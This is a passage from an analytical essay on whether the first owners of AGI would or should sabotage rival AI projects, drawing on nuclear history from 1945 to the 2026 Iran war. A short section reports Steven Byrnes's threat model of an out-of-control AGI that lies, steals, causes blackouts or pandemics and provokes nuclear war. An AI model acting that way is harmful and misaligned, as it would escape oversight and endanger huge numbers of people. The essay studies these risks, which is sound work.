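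In a comment on that analysis, Herd called nuclear weapons "the gun humanity has pointed at its own head" and recommended *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. As Herd summarises it, Byrnes also concludes that a pre-emptive act may be necessary, but focuses on unaligned AGIs. He expects such an AGI to attack early, before people have secured their networks, chiefly by provoking a full nuclear war.

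In another text, which the reader Max Ra quotes, Byrnes lists advantages that an out-of-control AGI would have over a good one. It could steal, lie and cause blackouts or pandemics, and it wouldn't need to get different groups of people to agree.

The kind of attack Byrnes describes would use existing weapons, so it needs no hidden factories and could come while AI is about as capable as people and seems fairly manageable. Herd considers it less likely than his own scenario, because he expects the first AGIs to follow orders and their owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks. Securing nuclear command systems would help against both kinds of attacker and wouldn't require anyone to sabotage a rival.

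### Whether a slow takeoff can produce a decisive lead

Herd assumes that the leader in a slow takeoff will have no overwhelming advantage at first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had argued that such an advantage was quite possible. He started from Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Several times since that revolution began, he claimed, one country has been strong enough to conquer the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should give the same advantage as 30 years did then. Technology projects often have leads of that size, and Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could take over the world at more than 30%.

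The usual objection was that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that a project doesn't need to, because it can use everyone's public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. Christiano answered that it also has to trade for chips, energy and other people's private technology, so a project that keeps everything to itself will fall behind others that sell what they make.

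Kokotajlo later found that he had also confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If most of their acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance between them grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks. Public research acts like that wind, so a project that relies on it will find a three-year lead very hard to keep as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo still thinks such a lead would probably be decisive if it lasted.

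There is a similar disagreement about economic power. RAND, an American research institute, describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until they erase an early lead in AGI, and another in which the leader makes its advantage permanent.

By Kokotajlo's reckoning, the average American lead of seven months over China is worth 30 years of industrial-era progress only if progress is about 51 times as fast as it was then. If the world economy grew at 50 times its present rate, it would double every five or six months, and AI would be far beyond the early systems Herd has in mind. At ten times the industrial pace, the leader would need a three-year lead. Herd and Kokotajlo could therefore both be right, because the leader could be too weak to dominate at first but strong enough later if it keeps its lead. This gives a cautious leader a reason to wait, but waiting also gives rivals time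 to catch up or steal the technology.

### How much time an attack buys

A leader that doesn't wait needs its sabotage to keep working. Suppose it has a seven-month lead and stops developing more powerful AI to work only on making AI safe. Its first attack delays its rival by six months. The rival then improves its backups, moves equipment and replaces vulnerable software, so the second attack delays it by only three months, the third by one and a half, and so on. However many attacks the leader makes, the total delay is less than 12 months, which gives it less than 19 months including its original lead. If the safety work takes 24 months, the rival will catch up before it is finished.

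The result depends heavily on how fast the rival learns. The leader would need eight attacks to get its 24 months if each did two-thirds as much damage as the one before, but only three if each delayed the rival by a full six months. Each additional attack would also give the rival another reason to retaliate.

Even a permanent delay might not give the winners long to think. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, Cederborg imagines an AI that removes every rival for good and gives its makers unlimited time before they launch a far more powerful successor. He worries that the makers will start to compete with one another.

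In his main example, the makers are people who have enhanced their own intelligence, one generation after another. The newest generation realises that the latest enhancement has changed its values. The others can vote to exclude it if they find out, so it has reason to push for a launch before they notice. As the most intelligent group, it may also be good at persuading them. In a simpler example, a launch requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum, and the group with that majority is slowly losing it. It may prefer to launch now, even though further study might reveal a flaw in the plan.

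Cederborg gives a real example of such a flaw. Parliamentarian CEV, a prominent proposal for an AI that would act on the combined wishes of humanity, turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and nobody noticed this for years.

His enhanced humans are very different from a company that hacks its rivals' data centres, but an ordinary government could face the same pressure. A president who controls the first AGI may have only a few years left in office and may not trust the next president with it. Delaying foreign projects by ten years wouldn't make such a president willing to wait that long.

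### How many projects it has to stop

The number of rivals matters as much as the length of the delay. Suppose there are ten rival projects and the leader has a 90% chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With three rivals it would be 73%, and with thirty only 4%. To have a 95% chance of stopping all ten, the leader would need about a 99.5% chance against each.

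Real outcomes wouldn't be independent. If all ten projects used the same vulnerable software, one method might work against all of them or none, and the chance of complete success could approach 90%. But if the first attack warned the other nine projects, the chance could be well below 35%.

Similar arithmetic counts against doing nothing. If ten owners of AGI each have a 1% chance of ordering an attack in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 10%. With a hundred owners, it is 63%. Herd thinks humanity could survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments for a while, though not indefinitely.

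Herd suggests that a loose coalition of AGIs and their owners could catch new projects by watching everyone, perhaps with encryption that protects privacy, though he doesn't know whether that is possible. One commenter gave universal surveillance at most a 70% chance of working technically, and asked how it would cover failed states and criminal groups. The same commenter thought it was perhaps the least popular policy in the world and preferred to regulate hardware. Herd shares Yudkowsky's worry that better algorithms would soon undermine hardware controls, though another commenter thought algorithms had improved much less than Herd supposed.

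### Who would give the order

Several readers doubted that an AI company would attempt any of this. Breaking into other countries' computers is illegal, and one commenter pointed out that the leading companies generally obey the law. He also expected that if most people didn't believe in the danger, the public would be furious with an AI that sabotaged other projects. *Forethought's AGI and World Government* gives another reason to doubt that a company could dominate the world. The company's own government has far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once it looks too powerful.

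Herd also expects governments to end up in charge of AGI. In *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, he notes that they don't need to build AGI to control it, because they have a monopoly on force. By March 2025, in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, he thought they would probably pursue AGI and try to keep others from getting it. He was unsure whether they would act in time, or whether it would be good if they did. Soon afterwards, he drafted a comment to the White House in *Seth Herd's Shortform*. He reasoned that if American officials saw AGI's importance for national security soon enough, they might work with China to slow its spread.

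Without such cooperation, a government that sabotages a foreign project is attacking another state. One commenter thought a software attack on a data centre was unlikely to lead to nuclear war, since no other conflict in almost eighty years had done so. Herd agreed that nobody would launch missiles over a ruined data centre. He was worried about the threats other countries might make once they realised that the United States was taking control of the future, and about how the United States would respond.

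A government might also hesitate because it can't tell how strong it is. One reader of Kokotajlo's argument expected several projects to have a decisive advantage at different times and never use it, because none could be certain they had it. The commenter who doubted that companies would act thought it unreasonable to be more than 80% confident that the United States would block every adversary's project in time. He pointed out that the United States had not stopped the Soviet atomic project, even though doing so might have left it the world's only nuclear power.

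## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was once in something like the position of Herd's leader. No other country had nuclear weapons from July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. American leaders knew that their main rival would want the bomb, and several eminent people urged them to keep the monopoly by force, but the United States never tried to.

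If the United States could have stopped the Soviet atomic project and chose not to, the first owner of an AGI might make the same choice. If it never had the means, the main lesson is how little a head start may be worth, even with the most powerful weapon built up to that time.

### A small arsenal

The monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives totals of two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The older estimates compiled in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* are higher, but they also show more than half of the bombs being added in the last year. The totals overstate how ready the force was. In early 1947 the country probably had parts for about seven bombs, and none was fully assembled.

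Most of these bombs were about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki, and military planners did not expect them to win a war quickly. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that they saw the atomic bomb as a better tool for the kind of bombing done in the Second World War. Under their first plan, from 1946, bombers would attack Soviet industry from bases in Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised for a possible invasion.

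A 1949 study given to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, estimated that dropping atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might strengthen it. The United States did not have 70 bombs until that year. The planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of western Europe even if the cities were bombed.

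All of these were plans for a world war. The United States had no separate plan to destroy only the Soviet atomic programme, so a preventive attack (one meant to stop a rival from growing stronger, rather than to head off an imminent assault) would probably have started a world war.

### Four years of wrong estimates

Anyone who wanted to stop the Soviet project had to know how far along it was. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946, American analysts expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb five days later. Their most probable date was almost four years too late, and their earliest possible date was about ten months too late.

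Most of the error came from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had taken control of the rich deposits they knew of outside the Soviet Union and restricted exports of equipment for processing the ore. Geological surveys from before the war suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, so the analysts assumed that a shortage was holding the Soviet project back. But Soviet miners were already extracting lower-grade ore in the Urals.

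The analysts had evidence that should have changed their minds. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Factories can use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and there was no other plausible use for so much. Each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium. The CIA obtained shipping documents and tested samples, but its analysts still trusted the surveys. They reasoned that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a programme of that size, so the programme must be going badly.

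A government that restricts exports of AI chips could make the same mistake. Once it believes a rival can't get enough chips, it may explain away signs that the rival has managed without them.

Even in mid-1949, an estimate published by the National Security Archive kept mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb, though it mentioned signs that a plutonium plant was complete. Information about the locations of Soviet sites was also too poor for bombers to have destroyed the programme. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes a report, about a suspected plant near Tashkent, that relied on rumour and on one person who had returned from the area.

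The Americans were better at detecting a finished bomb. According to the National Security Archive, the United States had a basic network for detecting nuclear tests in routine operation by the spring of 1949. The network picked up traces of the Soviet explosion within days, but the test had already ended the American monopoly.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to use an international agreement to stop other countries from building atomic bombs. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Under *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger the world, starting with the uranium mines. Countries could still do harmless research under licence.

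International ownership was supposed to make inspection easier. If only the authority could run dangerous plants, any such plant run by a country would be an obvious violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what each country's reactors were for. The authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, so that its inspectors would always know at least as much as anyone trying to cheat.

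Baruch wanted punishment to be swift and certain, and he insisted that no country be able to veto it. He estimated that a country seizing one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the control system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying the existing ones. The Americans would then have given up their bombs before anyone could check whether Stalin was building his own. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs.

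Holloway (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, describes how Stalin had started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and how his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Molotov later proposed international inspection too, with Stalin's approval, but they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

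Molotov's accusation was partly fair. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, points out that if the agreement had collapsed, every country would have raced to build bombs, and the United States would probably have won because only it had built them before. Any AI agreement that requires the leader to stop will have a similar problem, because the leader's researchers will remember how they made its models even if it deletes them.

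Critch would call the Baruch Plan a pivotal process, because many countries would have taken part in it. The plan failed even though it had a powerful sponsor, the danger was easy to explain, and the Soviet Union was still several years from having a bomb. It probably had little chance once Stalin had decided he needed his own bomb.

### The advocates of preventive war

A few people concluded that if the Soviet Union would not accept international control, the United States should impose it. The best known was the philosopher Bertrand Russell. According to Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*, Russell thought a war in which only one side had atomic bombs would be terrible, but much less so than a later war in which both sides had them. He therefore wanted the United States to threaten war while it still had the monopoly, and he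 was prepared for it to carry out the threat, though he suspected the Americans were too humane to do it. His eventual aim was a world government.

After 1949 Russell became a leading critic of American Cold War policy and tended to deny having made the proposal. His change of mind was more consistent with the proposal than his denials were, since a threat that might have worked before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs could be suicidal afterward.

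Quester's list of advocates also includes Winston Churchill, then out of office; General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project; and the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on it. Life magazine later quoted von Neumann as saying in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

Several of the most public calls for war came after that test. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, had lectured on similar ideas since 1947, but lost his post only in 1950, when he recommended preventive war in a newspaper interview.

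Gentile recounts that a government board evaluating the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini Atoll advised the United States to rethink what counts as aggression, so that it could strike an enemy who was preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs marked these paragraphs for President Truman and left the decision to him. Truman, who later wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," did not adopt preventive war as a policy.

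### Why Washington declined

Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The Office of Net Assessment study also gives moral aversion as the most important reason the United States did not start one, and describes each of the practical explanations as incomplete. The Americans had few bombs, but they could have built more. Their armies in Europe were weak, but only because they had sent most of their soldiers home. They expected their monopoly to last longer, but even ten years of warning should have made somebody in the administration seriously consider such a war.

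The production figures support part of this. The United States built only four bombs in 1947 but 123 in 1949. Some of the increase came from better designs, but a government determined to keep its monopoly would surely have given production a higher priority in 1946.

But practical obstacles make the moral explanation hard to test. To stop the Soviet project, Truman would have had to kill a very large number of people, probably lose much of western Europe for a time, and then occupy the Soviet Union or keep bombing it whenever it rebuilt. Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs' next emergency war plan assumed that an atomic attack on 70 cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The diplomat George Kennan had also offered a much less destructive policy. He thought Stalin was more patient than Hitler, and that the Soviet system would eventually decay if the West stopped it from expanding.

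Even a victory over the Soviet Union would not have preserved the monopoly for good. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, so the United States would also have had to stop its own allies. Quester himself judged that a preventive war would have been far from a permanent solution.

The temptation to start a preventive war continued after 1949. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* examines the next five years, when the United States had far more bombs than the Soviet Union but its officials worried that the advantage would not last. He believes this impulse was stronger than many scholars have thought. President Eisenhower wondered in 1953 whether a duty to future generations might require the United States to choose the best moment for war, but his administration formally rejected the idea the following year. The American stockpile had by then passed 1,000 bombs, so a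 shortage of weapons can't explain that decision. The risk of Soviet retaliation, at least against Europe, had also grown.

### China in 1964 and 1969

The United States considered a more limited attack when China was close to its first bomb, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help to stop the Chinese programme, or at least tolerate an American attack on it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. American officials studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan, but a State Department analysis in 1964 found that an attack would delay the programme by only a few years and might miss some of the sites. In September President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without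 provocation.

China tested an atomic bomb a month later, and American intelligence had again misread the programme. Analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, probably not before the end of the year, but the Chinese used enriched uranium from a plant the analysts didn't think was ready. An attack on the suspected plutonium reactor would have left the fuel for the first bomb untouched.

In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. The Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing for a time, put their forces on alert and return to border talks. But the Soviet Union did not attack, and China, which had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, kept its nuclear programme.

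### Bostrom's test, and where the comparison fails

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses the American monopoly to ask whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to take control of the world. He thinks the United States may have had such an advantage, or could have built one if it had put all its effort into making bombs. It could then have threatened every country that started a nuclear programme, or used its position to bargain for a strong world government. It did neither successfully, so such an advantage doesn't make a takeover inevitable.

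Bostrom doesn't find this very reassuring. People hold back because they dislike large gambles, follow moral rules, disagree with one another and can't be sure they will win. A superintelligence might have none of these inhibitions, and it could make its owners much more certain of victory. An early AGI would remove less of that uncertainty, leaving its owners in a position closer to Truman's.

Truman's only forceful option was to kill people on an enormous scale. But the owners of an AGI might be able to begin with hacking that killed nobody, so the moral aversion that may have restrained American leaders in the 1940s would be weaker, at least at first. They would also have less time to think, because the American lead over China in AI is a matter of months, while the atomic monopoly lasted four years.

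Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Soviet spies stole secrets from the American project, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it. The supply of chips would still limit anyone who wanted to run millions of copies, but a thief could skip most of the work that took the Soviet Union four years.

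The American government owned all its atomic bombs, so a president could have ordered an attack in 1947 without asking a company for the weapon. Private companies lead in AI, however, and a company today may know that it has a decisive lead before its government does.

The most dangerous difference is that today's rivals already have nuclear weapons. In 1947 the Soviet Union could have answered an American attack by invading western Europe, but it could not have destroyed New York. China and Russia can destroy it now, and an attack that only stopped their AI projects would leave their missiles intact.

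## The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme

The United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes but attacked neither. Iran's enemies, by contrast, have used a computer worm, assassinations and air strikes against its nuclear programme for more than 15 years. This is the longest recent attempt to stop a single project by conventional means. Iran never had nuclear weapons, so the attackers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

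Their main target was enrichment. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, each of which increases it slightly. Most of the work comes at the start, so a country with uranium at 60% has already done well over nine-tenths of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

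### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Most investigators attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted writing it. The worm took over the industrial computers that ran the centrifuges and changed the speed of the rotors until some broke. Meanwhile it played the operators recordings of normal readings, so the machines seemed to fail for no reason. The control system had no internet connection, and the worm probably came in on a contractor's removable drive. Keeping a plant offline makes hacking slower and harder to repeat, but doesn't rule it out.

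In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They thought Stuxnet was a plausible cause, but centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, and nobody outside Iran knows how many failures the worm caused.

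Estimates of the delay vary even more. Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, according to a 2012 account by David Sanger in the New York Times. Albright's group concluded in 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not stopped Iran from building up its stock of low-enriched uranium. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), called the evidence of damage circumstantial. She argued that the attack was neither very effective nor well timed, and that it may even have helped Iran on balance.

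Much of this dispute is about what to compare Iran's progress with. International inspectors counted about 4,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in mid-2009, 3,800 in early 2010 and 4,800 by November 2010. If the missing machines would otherwise have run normally, Iran lost about three months' output. Its total output still rose, because the remaining machines worked better. To get a delay of two years, one has to assume that Iran would have expanded the plant rapidly without the worm, which may be true but can't be established from the inspectors' figures.

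The worm also spread far beyond Natanz, to around 100,000 computers, and security researchers found it in June 2010. They then published detailed accounts of how it worked, so Iran could repair the weaknesses the worm had used and anyone else could study it.

### Killing the scientists

Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers linked to the nuclear programme, most of them with bombs. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. Another target, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bombing in November 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation three months later. The killings had no visible effect on enrichment. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice as many as at the time of the Stuxnet attack.

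Running centrifuges is an industrial job that many trained people can do, so losing a few experts matters little. Designing a warhead may depend on a smaller group. Israel evidently thought so, because its targets included Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom it regarded as the father of Iran's weapons work. He was killed with a remotely operated gun in November 2020.

Within a week, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20% and threatened to restrict inspections. Iran did both in early 2021. That April an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran announced within days that it would enrich to 60%. Iran had been expanding the programme since 2019 in response to American sanctions, so the attacks were not the only reason for the escalation. But they gave Iranian politicians who wanted to go further a strong argument, and the programme was closer to a bomb after the two attacks than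 before them.

### Inspection by consent

In 2015 Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for 15 years. American officials estimated that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

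On those figures, the agreement added at least nine months to the time Iran would need. That is less than the 18 months to two years that American officials credited to Stuxnet, but the agreement also let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitor Iran's programme. They watched the enrichment plants, the workshops that made centrifuge parts and the supply of uranium ore. To build a bomb in secret, Iran would have needed a secret enrichment plant and secret sources of centrifuges and uranium. American analysts in the 1940s did not have this view of the Soviet supply chain.

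The agreement also had weaknesses. Its main limits would have expired, Iran kept its engineers and some of its centrifuges, and any government could withdraw. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites, and in June 2022 it had the remaining surveillance equipment for the agreement removed. The IAEA (2025) believes it can no longer fill the resulting gap in its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges.

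Sabotage may have helped make the agreement possible. Its defenders argue that Stuxnet gave sanctions time to work and gave Israel a reason not to bomb Iran in the meantime. Even if they are right, the sabotage only created a chance to negotiate. A project that wants to stop its AI rivals for good would still need something to negotiate about, and rivals willing to trust it after it had sabotaged them.

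### The strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy explains in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, though Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, for which it had little civilian use.

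The strikes did far more physical damage than Stuxnet had. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by Albright's institute that they knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the three plants.

American officials disagreed from the first week about how far the strikes had set Iran back. Trump announced that they had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. But an American official told NPR (2025) that an intelligence assessment had found only "limited" damage to critical infrastructure at Fordow, a plant deep inside a mountain. A leaked preliminary report by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that Iran could still have a weapon in nine months, according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*.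 The Pentagon's spokesman then put the setback at one to two years, probably closer to two.

The officials' estimates differed partly because nobody could inspect the underground halls. According to CSIS, damage above ground is easy to assess from satellite images, but any judgement about the halls is speculative. The officials were also not all estimating the same thing. Rebuilding an industry with 22,000 centrifuges would take years, but making one bomb from uranium already enriched to 60% would take far fewer machines and much less time, provided the uranium survived.

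Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb by the shorter route. They later settled on nine months to a year (Middle East Eye, 2026). By these estimates, the strikes added about six months, or between three and nine using the ends of both ranges. Both estimates count from a decision to build a bomb, so they don't forecast when Iran will have one.

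### What inspectors could no longer account for

When the bombing began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms. They stopped work when the bombing began, and by the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw them all from Iran. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could give no information about "the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile".

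As the strikes started, Iran warned the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. It promised to explain them in due time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The uranium is easy to move, since most of it is in cylinders the size of scuba tanks. Albright's institute thinks 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried in tunnels near the city of Isfahan, with the rest at Fordow and Natanz. But Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) says American intelligence reportedly believes Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow entrance. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to those tunnels.

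Inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If the attackers had waited a few days, they would have known more about the programme than they have learned since.

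Inspections have been hard to restore since Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. Iran agreed new procedures with the agency in Cairo that September, but cancelled them in November, on the day the agency's board passed another resolution demanding information. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that it couldn't discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the programme, and asked for assurances that the agency's data would stay confidential.

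Secrecy about its uranium suits Iran, which may have a good deal to hide. But Iran's worry about disclosure is also reasonable, because an honest list of where the uranium is would also be a list of targets. Any government that bombs a project and then asks to inspect what is left will face the same problem.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck command posts, air defences and missile sites. Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, both gave the nuclear programme as a main reason for the war. But the new damage to nuclear sites was modest. The IAEA saw from satellite images that strikes had damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use.

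After two months of war, American intelligence had not changed its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA finds little change in Iran nuclear program after war* (2026) reports that the IAEA's June assessment was also almost the same as the one it had issued the day before the war. The enrichment plants were already in ruins, so bombing them could achieve little. The uranium mattered more now, and it was either deep underground or somewhere the attackers didn't know about.

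An unchanged estimate can mean that Iran has not rebuilt anything important since June 2025, or that it has done so without outsiders seeing it. It is hard to tell which, because inspectors are shut out of every site except the Bushehr power station.

In June 2026 the two sides reached an initial deal to end the war. The Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a draft under which Iran would have diluted its enriched uranium and the United States would have waived sanctions. The fighting soon resumed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that by July, American analysts saw the countries as stuck between peace and war and thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position.

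Attention has since moved to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) named it as a place where Iran might rebuild its centrifuge work, from making parts to enriching uranium. Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike it, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

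By early December there was still no settlement. In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that inspectors had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, as Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's security chief has ruled out sending the uranium abroad, and Stephen N R writes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90%. On 4 December, CBS News reported in *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* that American forces were blockading Iran's ports and that Trump had said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

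### Iraq, Syria and the wider record

Israel had tried a preventive attack long before Stuxnet. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. For many years supporters of such strikes treated this one as the model, because it took only minutes and Iraq did not have a bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

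Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, used Iraqi sources to reconstruct what happened inside the programme. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), she argues that Iraq had been drifting towards having the option to build nuclear weapons, without making a determined effort to build them. The attack provoked Saddam Hussein into starting a secret weapons programme. It also forced his scientists to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder for them than producing plutonium. They wasted a lot of time and money, but a decade later Iraq was almost able to build a bomb.

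On her account, the strike delayed one route to a bomb but made Iraq determined to pursue another. It also made the programme much harder to find. The US Air Force's survey of the 1991 Gulf War records that planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began. Inspectors later found more than 20. The Iraqi programme ended because Iraq lost the war and had to let inspectors in, and Israel could not have counted on either when it struck in 1981.

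Israel's 2007 attack on Syria turned out much better for Israel. Its aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, did not retaliate and apparently did not start again. Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, so Syria's leaders could avoid public humiliation. Syria also had no nuclear industry of its own with which to rebuild, and a civil war began there four years later.

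In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared the attacks on nuclear facilities that they could identify from the Second World War to 2007. There were more than a dozen, including Allied raids on the heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iraqi raids on Bushehr. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that attacks can delay a bomb under some conditions, chiefly when they destroy something the programme needs and can't easily replace. They doubted that these conditions would hold for Iran, which had spread out its sites and could build its own centrifuges.

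This sample is too small to give a reliable success rate. Governments also choose targets they expect to be able to destroy, and several of these attacks took place during wars that would have disrupted the programmes anyway. In a companion study covering 1941 to 2000, the same two researchers examined when states attack nuclear programmes or seriously consider it. They found that a history of violent conflict, a highly autocratic target and opposed foreign policies each made this more likely. The study covered only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show what happens when the target has them.

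### How well the campaign worked

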